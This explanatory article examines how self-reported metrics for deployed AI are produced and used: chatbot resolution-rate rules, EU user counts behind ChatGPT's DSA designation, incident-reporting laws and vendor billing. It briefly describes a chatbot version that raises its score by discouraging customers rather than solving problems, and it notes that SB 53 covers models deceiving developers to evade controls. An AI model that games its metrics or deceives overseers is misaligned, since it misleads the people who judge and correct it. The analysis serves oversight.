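# Self-reported performance metrics in the oversight of deployed AI systems

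## What are self-reported metrics, and why do overseers rely on them?

A self-reported metric is a figure about an AI system's use or performance that comes from the company or agency running the system, or from the system itself. Examples include the number of people who use a chatbot each month, the share of complaints a support assistant settles, an automated car's crashes per million miles, and the error rate of a program that sorts benefit claims. Regulators, legislators, inspectors, corporate buyers and boards of directors use such figures to decide whether a system works, whether a law applies to it and whether to keep paying for it. For example, OpenAI's own count of ChatGPT users in the European Union can affect which legal duties the company has there.

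The operator is the company or agency that runs the system and holds its records. It may not have built the underlying model. For example, a retailer that runs its help page on another firm's language model is still the operator. An overseer is anyone who judges the system without helping to run it. The operator's own board of directors counts as an overseer because its members know the system through reports rather than daily work.

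*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more broadly, with three layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist might correct a single AI-generated report. In the systemic layer, developers monitor the system's aggregate behavior, and in the compliance layer, officers enforce regulations and contracts. The radiologist can look at the scan, but the further overseers are from individual cases, the more they rely on totals that someone else compiled.

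### From a log entry to a percentage

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a customer tells a retailer's support chatbot that her refund has not arrived. The chatbot answers that refunds take five working days. She has already waited nine, sees no point in repeating herself, and closes the window. The next day she telephones, and an employee finds that the money went to an expired card. A month later the retailer announces that its chatbot resolves 70% of customer enquiries, having counted her conversation as resolved.

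The chat software recorded the start of the conversation, each message with its time, and the closing of the window. A different system recorded the telephone call under a phone number instead of an account number, so nothing connects it to the chat. Engineers set this up when they installed the software, probably without thinking of it as a decision about measurement. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) lists the choices that produce operational data: which events the operator logs, how it defines them, which outcomes are available, and how it handles missing information (in this case, the call).

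Next, the conversation needs an outcome label. The retailer's product manager has kept the chatbot vendor's default rule, which counts a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves and does not write again within 24 hours. This is an assumed resolution, because the software counts the customer leaving without asking for more help as success. The manager could instead have had the chatbot ask the customer whether her problem was solved, or had a staff member or a second AI model review the transcript. Vendors' rules differ in how they determine whether a conversation was resolved.

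A rate also needs a denominator, the set of cases it covers. The month's log holds 10,000 conversations. In 2,000 of them, the customer typed nothing after the greeting. The software sent another 1,000, about suspected fraud, straight to staff. An analyst reasonably leaves out both groups because the chatbot never had a chance to help. That leaves 7,000 conversations, of which 4,900 are labeled "resolved".

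| Denominator | Conversations | Resolution rate (4,900 resolved) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the log | 10,000 | 49% |
| Leaving out empty conversations | 8,000 | 61% |
| Leaving out empty and fraud conversations | 7,000 | 70% |

All three percentages are correct. An engineer who wants to know how well the chatbot handles the topics it covers would use the 70% figure. A buyer who wants to know how much work it saves the support staff should add the fraud cases back, which gives 61%.

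The resolution rate also depends on how the retailer averages the results. Of the 7,000 conversations, 6,000 were in English, and the chatbot resolved 4,500 of those, or 75%. In Spanish it resolved 400 of 1,000, or 40%. Pooling all the conversations gives 70%, while giving the two languages equal weight gives 57.5%. Pooling is the usual method and is defensible, but someone who sees only the pooled figure can't tell that most Spanish conversations went unresolved, even under the retailer's generous rule.

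Finally, the communications team writes the announcement. The analyst's column heading specified conversations that had at least one customer message, did not involve fraud, and had no further message for a day, but the team writes "customer enquiries". By the time the overseer receives the number, engineers, a product manager, an analyst and a publicist have each made a decision that affects it.

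### Three ways for the figure to fail

Sometimes a reported total is wrong because of a counting error. A cashier who counts one bundle of notes twice reports too much money in the till. Similarly, a software fault that logs a conversation again each time the page reloads would inflate the retailer's totals. Anyone with the records can find the mistake by recounting.

Recounting does not help when the arithmetic is right but the metric's definition does not match what the overseer wants to know. A railway can correctly calculate punctuality for the trains that ran, but the figure leaves out cancelled trains, so a passenger can't use it to judge her chances of getting to work. The retailer's 70% has the same problem, because the rule counts customers who stopped replying, and a consumer regulator would want to know how many got their refunds.

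The system's behaviour can also change the figure without changing what the figure stands for. A waiter who gives comment cards only to tables that look happy raises the restaurant's satisfaction score without improving the food. Suppose the retailer updates its chatbot, and the new version gives longer, more final-sounding answers and mentions the telephone line less often. More customers give up, so resolutions rise to 5,600 out of 7,000, or 80%, although no additional refunds have arrived. This can happen without anyone miscounting, rewriting the rule or intending the result. It is enough for the developers to try several versions and keep the one with the highest score.

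A poorly defined metric is easy to confuse with one the system can influence, because both are inaccurate, but the poorly defined one can still help an overseer track change. A rule that counts a customer's silence as success overstates a chatbot's performance from the start. If the degree of overstatement stays constant, a rise from 70% to 75% may still indicate real improvement. Once the chatbot's own behaviour affects how many customers fall silent, the trend becomes as unreliable as the figure itself.

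### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists and social scientists met this last problem long before chatbots. In the early 1970s, central banks began to use the quantity of money as a guide for controlling inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money whose relation to nominal incomes had been steadiest. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked on this that year at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. His paper, now easiest to find as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), was about Britain's unhappy experience with the monetary approach it had adopted in 1971. Goodhart's law, in its first form, is that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

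In a later account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the law a humorous, throwaway line based on limited empirical observation. He grants that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened some of these relations anyway, but he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed worst for the very measures that the banks had chosen as targets. He also says that an authority that has set a target is tempted to show success, and may hold back when it notices that those it regulates are manipulating the outcome.

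The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not from Goodhart. She wrote it in 1997 in a discussion of examination performance, according to the glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, came to a similar conclusion from evaluating social programmes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces his statement and says that he arguably reached the conclusion first. Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to falsify it becomes, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. Campbell's law therefore covers damage to both the indicator and the work it measures.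 He illustrated both with police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a department solves. Officers could raise the rate by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, which would make the rate misleading. A burglar could also earn a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, perhaps including some he had not committed, which would undermine justice.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that nobody stated these laws formally, and they distinguish four forms of the effect. They argue that the effect matters more as more power goes into optimising the proxy (the measurable stand-in for the real goal), which makes it especially critical for AI. That seems right, but both laws describe tendencies without giving rates. An overseer who knows only that an operator gains from a high figure therefore has good reason to check it, but does not yet know that it is wrong.

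### Why overseers use the figures anyway

Overseers rely on self-reported metrics mostly because only the companies reporting them have the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an information asymmetry between developers and policymakers, in which developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose and how their models did in internal evaluations, but leave much of this undisclosed. After release, developers also know more about how their models are used. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides post-deployment information into data on model integration and usage, on how people use particular applications, and on impacts and incidents. Outsiders can collect some incidents from the news, but companies hold the usage logs.

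Incident counts alone do not give a rate, either. A public database may list every crash of an automated car, but calculating how often the cars crash also requires a measure of exposure, such as the miles driven. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* cites a case in which access to the operator's own mileage data made possible an exposure-adjusted comparison that public incident databases cannot provide. The paper therefore accepts that operators' access is often necessary and does not treat their evaluations as invalid. It recommends openness about definitions, data access and assumptions, with independent replication where feasible.

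Privacy law further limits what operators can share. Support logs can contain names, addresses, debts and illnesses, so an operator cannot simply hand them over. Sometimes the law even bars the operator from computing the figure itself. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), on AI in hiring, points out that the EU's AI Act requires companies to monitor a system's performance throughout its life but does not specify how. To test whether a hiring system disadvantages a protected group, a company needs to know which applicants belong to that group. The only potentially relevant legal route to that information is explicit, freely given consent, and European data protection authorities doubt that consent is free where one side has power over the other, as an employer has over an applicant.

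Checking outcomes is also expensive. To find out what happened to the refund, somebody has to phone the customer or match the chat to payment records, and do this for enough customers to support a conclusion about all 7,000. Participants in workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2025 named the cost of comprehensive monitoring as a barrier, and some said that organisations may avoid monitoring because of it (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*).

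### What NIST found about monitoring

That document, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, is the broadest official survey of the problem so far. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and a larger one with 157 attendees. (These add up to 216, but the document's appendix also gives a total of over 250 without explaining the difference.) Staff took notes but made no recordings. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from 87 papers. The document lists difficulties that practitioners and researchers named. It does not measure how common each one is, and the Center did not test any operator's figures.

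Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: how people and the system interact, and whether its outputs are transparent and of high quality
- security: where the system is open to attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it adheres to laws, standards and guidelines
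- large-scale impacts: its wide downstream effects on people

They admit that the categories overlap. A company will present a resolution rate as a measure of functionality, for example, but under the retailer's rule it measures human behaviour, namely how often customers leave.

The participants' main complaint about methods was the lack of standards. One said that teams use different logic to generate their metrics from one use case to the next, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning from the literature that a lack of standard metrics can make performance measures misleading. A buyer may therefore be unable to compare two vendors' resolution rates, even if both are correct. Ground truth, meaning reliable labels for what actually happened, is also scarce. After deployment, it often arrives late, is expensive or does not exist. This shortage probably explains much of the appeal of rules like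 the retailer's, since silence is easy to record. Asking users introduces its own bias, as one participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or only the unhappy ones to respond.

Data sharing was also poor. Participants mentioned weak incentives to report incidents and a good deal of proprietary information, and according to the literature, activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. Operators and developers also have limited information about each other. A model's developer does not learn how people use it unless the company deploying it monitors that use and passes the information on, so one firm's self-reported metric may depend on another's.

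Participants brought up Goodhart's law and the streetlight effect, which is the habit of searching where data are easy to get. One asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" Rao and colleagues don't answer this, and they list the relationship between monitoring and auditing among the open questions.

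## What do regulators decide from the figures that AI companies report?

In the European Union, the user count that a company reports can determine which rules it has to follow. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on illegal and harmful content online, requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly EU users at least every six months. If a company reports 45 million or more users for a service, about a tenth of the EU's population, the European Commission can designate the service a "very large" platform or search engine. The company must then assess and reduce the risks that the service poses to minors, elections and public security, among other things. It must also give approved researchers access to data and pay for yearly audits. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaches.

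OpenAI has published five of these counts for ChatGPT search, the part of the chatbot that looks things up on the web.

| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The second count fell less than four million short of the threshold, and the third was more than two and a half times the threshold. On 31 August 2026 the Commission acted on OpenAI's number and designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to receive that status. The advertising news site PPC Land (2026) reports that the Commission's list of designated services gives the 159.1 million figure, with the caveat that providers supply the user counts and that the Commission publishes them without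 endorsing the providers' methods, which it may still assess later.

In *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission gives the company four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", to meet the additional duties. Press accounts give different deadlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, says the end of November, and PPC Land says the end of December.

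### Why the decision took ten months

OpenAI reported the figure of 120.4 million in October 2025, and the Commission took about ten months to act on it, although it was far above the threshold. The delay came from the difficulty of deciding what kind of service ChatGPT is, not from its size. In February 2026, an article on the legal forum Verfassungsblog had already called the quantitative case unambiguous.

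The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT sometimes does this and sometimes answers from what its model learned in training. A specialist quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* objected that only some of ChatGPT's features are search in the strict sense. The other category, online platform, covers social networks and marketplaces. Platform law generally shields a company from liability for what its users upload. Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that treating a chatbot as a platform would have implied that the model's answers are somebody else's content.

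On 2 February 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told members of the European Parliament that she aimed to finish in the first quarter of the year. *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'* (Stieffatre) cites a Commission source who already regarded ChatGPT as "like a search engine" because it can send people to websites. On 21 April *EU to Classify ChatGPT as VLOSE Under Digital Services Act* (Chandler, 2026) relayed a German newspaper's report that the decision would come within days, but it came four months later. The difficulty of classifying ChatGPT therefore explains the wait over the winter well, but the wait over the summer less well, since the Commission seems to have settled on its answer by then.

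The Commission eventually called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to queries by searching the web. This leaves the scope of the new duties uncertain. Stan cites Politico's reporting that the designation does not cover most of the chatbot's conversations. If a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, the DSA should apply, but it may not apply if the conversation moves on to whom to vote for.

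In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), Vermeulen and Lemoine, who had explored ways of designating ChatGPT three years earlier, are more hopeful about the law's reach. They acknowledge that search users are only a fraction of ChatGPT's EU users and that most people experience the product through chat. However, the law also obliges OpenAI to assess risks from "related systems", and they see a case for including the chat function among these. The Commission also gains powers to investigate such systems. The user count settled whether OpenAI falls under the stricter regime, but not how much of the product does.

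### Who counts as a user

Under the DSA, an "active recipient" of a search engine is a person who enters a query and sees indexed information in response. Each month, the operator counts each such person in the EU only once, however often they search. It then averages the monthly totals over six months.

Under Recital 77 of the DSA's preamble, which explains how to count users, operators should avoid counting a person twice where they can. They may leave out bots and do not have to track individuals. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* notes that the Commission published further guidance in 2023.

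An operator still has to decide how to count users. A person without an account who uses ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop may look like two people. If the model runs a search but doesn't use the results in its answer, the operator has to decide whether the user has seen indexed information. It also has to decide which features count as search. OpenAI has confirmed that its EU figures cover only search use, as PYMNTS reported. OpenAI's help page with the latest count, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, gives the total, the period and the feature, but not the method. OpenAI says it calculated the average only to comply with the DSA and that nobody should rely on it for other purposes.

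The design of the product also affects the count. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, point out that ChatGPT determines when to search, so people can become active recipients without asking for a search or noticing one. They cite an estimate that ChatGPT runs a search for 46% of prompts. Because the model decides when to search and every user has access to the feature, they argue that all ChatGPT users should count towards the threshold.

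A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 100 million people in the EU use a chatbot, that each sends 20 prompts a month, and that the chatbot searches at random on a share *p* of prompts. A person stays out of the count only if none of the 20 prompts triggers a search, which has probability (1 − *p*)^20. The count in millions is therefore

100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^20).

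If the chatbot searches on 1% of prompts, the operator reports 18 million users. If it searches on 5%, the operator reports 64 million, even though it has no more customers than before. The count passes 45 million when the chatbot searches on about 3% of prompts. At 10% the count is 88 million, and searching more often than that makes little difference because almost every user is already counted. Real users vary more than this. Someone who wants help only with poems may never trigger a search, so the real increase would be more gradual.

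OpenAI's count nearly quadrupled between the first two periods. During those months, the company launched search for paying subscribers at the end of October 2024, extended it to free accounts in December, and stopped requiring an account in February 2025. The published totals do not separate people new to ChatGPT from existing users who had just gained access to search.

A company facing the DSA's threshold of 45 million users benefits from a low user count, whereas the retailer in the earlier example benefited from a high resolution rate. A company close to the threshold could lower its count by making search a button that people have to press instead of a default. Such changes would not have mattered much for ChatGPT, because OpenAI would have had to remove 72% of the 159.1 million users it reported to get below the threshold.

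### Roblox and the narrow margin

Roblox, a gaming service on which users build games for one another, was much closer to the threshold. The Commission designated it a very large platform on the same day as ChatGPT, with a declared 46.6 million monthly users. That is 1.6 million, or 3.4% of Roblox's total, above the threshold of 45 million, so a small counting error could change which rules apply. For example, if a hypothetical 4% of the users counted were duplicates, such as children who play on both a tablet and a console, the corrected figure would be 44.7 million.

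The published figures are less exact than they look. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, Roblox estimated its average number of users, while Reddit, which the Commission designated along with Roblox and ChatGPT, gave an upper limit of "no more than" 57.2 million. An overseer with limited time to check methods should start with Roblox's estimate, even though ChatGPT has more than three times as many users.

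A company's duties do not end as soon as its service falls below 45 million users. The Commission can revoke a designation if the service stays below that number for a whole year. It revoked the designation of Stripchat, a live-video site, in May 2025, and PPC Land reports that the additional duties lapsed four months later. A designated company would therefore gain little from a single favourable recount, but a company that has never reached 45 million has a stronger reason to count cautiously.

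### The Zalando ruling

On 3 September 2025 the General Court of the EU ruled on how to count an online platform's users when the operator cannot separate them from the site's other users. Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, sells its own stock and also lets other sellers offer goods on its site. Only the second activity makes it an online platform under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The site had more than 83 million monthly users, but Zalando argued that only about 30 million counted as users of the platform, a figure it based on the outside sellers' share of the value of its sales.

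The court rejected the calculation. Under the DSA, a person who sees information from an outside seller can count as a user of the platform even without buying anything, and sales do not measure how many people saw such listings. Since Zalando could not tell which of its 83 million users had seen them, the court held that the Commission could assume that all of them had. Zalando said it would appeal.

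The ruling makes the operator suffer the consequences of its own poor records, which seems fair because nobody else could have kept better ones. With chatbots, it may also mean that if a company could not tell which conversations used web search, the Commission might count all of its users, a result Lorente and Gardhouse reach by a different argument. The Commission did not have to decide this for OpenAI, whose search users alone were well over the threshold.

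### Error rates and incident reports

European and Californian laws require several other reports on AI systems in use. Unlike the DSA's user count, which can trigger a decision automatically at a fixed number, most of these reports do not.

| Law | What the company reports | Who receives it | What it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Accuracy and error indicators for automated content moderation | The public, including regulators | Whether to investigate a service's moderation |
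| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | The national market surveillance authority | Whether to order a correction or withdraw the system |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents and corrective measures | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Whether to examine the model or demand changes |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Emergency response and a yearly summary for the legislature and governor |
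| California's SB 243 | Number of referrals to crisis services | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Public information and suicide-prevention policy |

The DSA's moderation reports come closest to a performance score. A platform that removes posts automatically must publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of its software. Very large platforms must break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language, which would reveal a gap like the retailer's between English and Spanish. But the law does not prescribe a single way to calculate an error rate.

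If a platform's software removes 1,000 posts, 100 of the people affected appeal, and 40 win, the platform could report an error rate of 4% of removals or 40% of appeals. Neither figure includes wrongful removals that nobody appealed or harmful posts that the software missed. A regulator comparing two platforms has to know which calculation each used.

The AI Act also requires companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include severe harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

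These duties depend on the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU postponed in 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. European authorities will therefore have to wait for regular reports on most high-risk systems. The separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

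SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, gives developers that train the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Large developers must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally.

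Comparing incident counts, like comparing car crash counts, requires a measure of exposure. A developer that reports ten incidents may have five times as many users as one that reports two, or it may look harder for problems.

SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which are designed to keep up a human-like relationship with the user. It requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, operators must report annually how many referrals they made in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols. The state will publish the data.

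The number of referrals depends on the chatbot as well as the people using it. If an operator makes its software more cautious, referrals will rise even if no more users are in danger. A fall could mean that fewer people were suicidal, or that the chatbot missed more of those who were. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, which should help, but regulators can't tell from the referral count alone why it changed.

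### OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI claimed more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first percentage corresponds to about 1.2 million people a week.

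The first percentage is a share of users and the second a share of messages. If someone sends 200 messages in a week and mentions suicide in one of them, that person counts toward the user rate, but only one of their 200 messages counts toward the message rate. The message rate therefore makes the problem look smaller, and the user rate is better for estimating how many people may need help.

OpenAI produced the estimates by defining the conversations it was looking for, having outside mental-health experts review the definitions, and measuring how often ChatGPT conversations fitted them. It warned that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly because such conversations are rare, and that later figures may not be comparable.

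Suppose a detector wrongly flags one in every thousand users who show no sign of suicidal intent. These errors would add about 0.1 percentage points to the estimated share of users who do show signs, or two-thirds of the rate OpenAI reported. A detector that misses people who hint at their plans would lower the estimate. Outsiders cannot tell which error is larger without access to a sample of conversations.

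OpenAI also reported that, in difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, ChatGPT's updated model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose both the conversations and the standard, and the figures don't measure how the model behaves in ordinary use.

OpenAI's estimates came too late to inform the first official steps on such chatbots in the United States. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children. California's governor signed SB 243 on 13 October, two weeks before OpenAI published its estimates. The law does not require operators to publish an equivalent rate. Operators will report referrals from 2027, but to compare those with the 1.2 million people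 a week, a legislator would first have to find out how many referrals went to the same person.

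## What does a customer-service resolution rate count?

Companies that use an AI chatbot for customer support usually judge it by its resolution rate, the share of support conversations that count under a stated rule as solved by the AI. Vendors' rules differ most in how they treat customers who stop replying.

*Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, a buyer's guide from the software company Intercom, which sells the support chatbot Fin, warns that two vendors can both claim "80% automation" and mean different things. One may be reporting its deflection rate, the share of enquiries that never reach a human agent. Someone who opens the help window, reads an article and gives up counts as deflected. The other may be reporting its containment rate, the share of chatbot conversations that never reach a human, whether or not the chatbot solved the problem.

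A resolution rate should count only solved problems, but vendors rarely know which problems were solved. In a confirmed resolution, the customer says that the answer helped. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's help page on billing, gives "Ok thanks" as an example. The retailer's customer with the missing refund, who simply left, counted as an assumed resolution. Intercom includes both confirmed and assumed resolutions in Fin's resolution rate, although operators can also chart them separately, as Sher's *Fin AI Agent reporting* explains.

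### An example with 1,000 conversations

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations in a month. In 350 of them, the customer confirms that the problem is solved. In 300, the chatbot hands the customer to a human. In the other 350, the customer gets an answer and never writes again.

The resolution rate is 35% if only confirmed cases count, and 70% if customers' silence also counts as resolution. The containment rate is also 70%, because 700 of the 1,000 conversations never reached a human. A resolution rate that counts all silence is therefore the containment rate with a more favorable name. The deflection rate can be even higher. If another 500 people read a help article and left without starting a conversation, it is 1,200 out of 1,500, or 80%.

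To find the true rate, let *q* be the share of the silent customers whose problem the chatbot solved. Then

true resolution rate = (350 + 350 × *q*) / 1,000.

Since *q* can be anything from 0 to 1, the true rate lies between 35% and 70%. If the chatbot helped a fifth of the silent customers, the rate is 42%. If it helped four-fifths, the rate is 63%. An operator that counts silence as resolution would report 70% in both cases.

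The log cannot narrow this range, because a customer who left satisfied and one who gave up produce the same record. The chatbot helped 350 of the 650 customers who replied, or 54%. Nothing in the data supports applying that rate to the silent customers, since people who reply may differ from people who don't. Narrowing the range would require following up with some of the silent customers.

The range also depends on assuming that every confirmation is correct and that a conversation handed to a human is never an AI resolution. The first assumption can easily fail, because a customer may type "ok thanks" before trying the instructions and find out an hour later that they don't work. If 35 of the 350 confirmations were wrong, the range would become 31.5% to 66.5%.

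The range is as wide as the share of silent conversations, so readers can work out both ends if the operator publishes that share next to its resolution rate.

### How three vendors apply their rules

Fin, Zendesk and the chatbot in HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent* all count some customers who stop replying as successes, but under different conditions. Intercom's written definition sets no fixed waiting period for Fin, but one of the company's support engineers gave it as 24 hours in a thread on Intercom's customer forum, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025). Intercom also lets operators choose how long Fin waits before it treats a customer as inactive and closes the conversation.

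| | Fin | Zendesk (since May 2026) | HubSpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | 24 hours, according to Intercom's engineer | 72 hours without a follow-up | 72 hours after the customer's last message |
| Silence | Solved if Fin's last message was an answer, but not if it was a question | Solved for the dashboard rate, but free of charge unless a language model judges the request resolved | Solved if the chatbot cited a source or carried out an action |
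| Customer comes back | Intercom removes the resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation | A follow-up within 72 hours prevents a resolution | The label stays after 72 hours, and a late email reply can lead to a second charge |
| Handover to a human | Not solved if the customer asked for one, but solved if staff step in unasked after an answer | Not solved | Not solved if the customer's messages triggered it, but staff taking over unasked makes no difference |
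| Who assigns the label | Intercom's software | A language model that Zendesk runs | HubSpot's software, under a fixed rule |

Under these rules, the customer who closed the chat window and telephoned about her refund the next day could count as a success for all three vendors. Intercom removes a resolution only when the customer returns to the same conversation, and a telephone call is a different one. HubSpot would count her chat as resolved if the chatbot had linked to the refund policy. Zendesk would include the chat in its dashboard rate, and whether it also charged for it would depend on how its language model classified the transcript. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, which describes the company's earlier rule, states that one person's visits over several channels are separate interactions.

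HubSpot fixes its label after 72 hours, so even a complaint on the fourth day does not change it. Fin's rule is better for the buyer because Intercom deducts the resolution if the customer comes back, even in a later billing period. However, Intercom contradicts itself on its help page about customers who ask for a human. It says it never charges for those conversations, but also says that if Fin is set to collect information before the handover and the customer stops replying at that stage, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

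### When an AI model decides what was solved

Zendesk uses an automated grader, a model that decides whether another model's output counts as a success. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* and *Resolution rate optimization*, from the chatbot vendor Ada, describe similar arrangements. Once a chat has been idle for 24 hours, or an email exchange for 72, Ada's grader reads the conversation and labels it resolved if the chatbot's answers were relevant, accurate and safe, and no human had to take over.

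Grading conversations is better than counting every silence as a resolution, because a grader can detect that the chatbot answered the wrong question. But the grader has access only to the conversation and the company's own help material, so it cannot detect, for example, that a refund went to an expired card.

When Ada tested an early version of its grader, built on GPT-4, the grader agreed with a human reader 80–90% of the time, according to an OpenAI customer story about Ada. At that rate, the two would disagree about 100 to 200 of the 1,000 conversations in the example. Because both read the same transcript, their agreement shows that the grader reads competently but not whether the customer got the refund. Operators who disagree with a label can tell Ada, which uses their comments to improve the grader but does not change the label.

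Vendors also revise their graders, which can change the rate even when the chatbot stays the same. In February 2025, Ada gave its grader more company information to check answers against, expecting it to mark fewer conversations inaccurate (*Improved AR Calculation with Additional Grounding Factors*). From 10 November 2026, Ada is gradually introducing another version, which leaves spam and bare greetings out of the denominator. If 100 of 1,000 conversations were of this kind and the grader counted 550 of the others as resolved, the rate would rise from 55% to 61%. Ada keeps the old labels on past conversations, so an operator's chart may show a jump on the day of the switch.

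Zendesk made a larger change on 18 May 2026. It now splits the conversations that its chatbot finished alone into "verified" resolutions, which the grader accepted, and "contained" resolutions, which the grader did not accept. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the denominator of the automated resolution rate is still all conversations, including small talk and those that ended with a human. The numerator used to include only verified resolutions, but now includes contained ones too.

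In the 1,000-conversation example, suppose Zendesk's grader marks the 350 confirmed cases and 200 of the 350 silent ones as satisfactorily resolved. The old formula gives 55% and the new one 70%, because the new one also counts the 150 silent conversations that the grader did not mark as resolved. Zendesk warned its customers that their rate might rise, and said the new categories give a fuller view of the work its chatbots do. The dashboard shows the two kinds separately.

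One day after the change took effect, Zendesk updated Marshall's *What is AI resolution rate and how to measure it*, a marketing article that recommends a stricter standard. Marshall criticises platforms that count abandoned chats as resolutions. She writes that only issues completed "without escalation or follow-up should count" and that containment may overstate success.

Zendesk also applied the new categories to conversations up to two years old. This keeps the trend on the dashboard consistent, but the dashboard's figures for past months can now differ from those in reports printed earlier. A director whose board papers show 55% for April 2026 could open the dashboard in June and find 70% for the same month.

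### How the rate becomes an invoice

Several vendors charge for each resolution, so the label used in the performance report also determines the bill. Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution. In the example, the monthly bill would be $346.50 if only confirmed cases counted, but it is up to $693 because a customer's silence also counts. HubSpot deducts credits for each resolution. Atlassian's chatbot is currently free, but the company plans to charge per resolution. Zendesk draws the cost of verified resolutions from a prepaid allowance and lets administrators trace the usage to individual support tickets.

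The vendors argue that charging per resolution ties their income to results. A vendor that charges per message or per user account earns the same amount whether or not its chatbot helps anyone, whereas one that charges per resolution earns nothing when the chatbot fails. Zendesk says it does not charge for quick but unhelpful answers. Intercom presents its pricing as a matter of trust and fairness. *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge*, from the research firm Forrester, also describes payment for verified resolutions as aligning the commercial model with business outcomes.

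This argument works when customers signal that Fin has failed. If a customer demands a human, Intercom usually loses its 99 cents, so it has a reason to improve Fin's answers to the questions that lead to such demands. But Intercom earns as much when a customer silently gives up as when Fin solves the problem. Sher says that a frustrated customer who leaves after an answer without asking for further help counts as an assumed resolution, and that Intercom charges for it. She advises operators to set Fin to hand over when it detects frustration. Fin's marketing piece *AI Resolution Rate* claims that Fin counts only "genuine, positive resolutions" and that buyers pay only when the problem is solved, but Intercom's billing rule does not support that claim.

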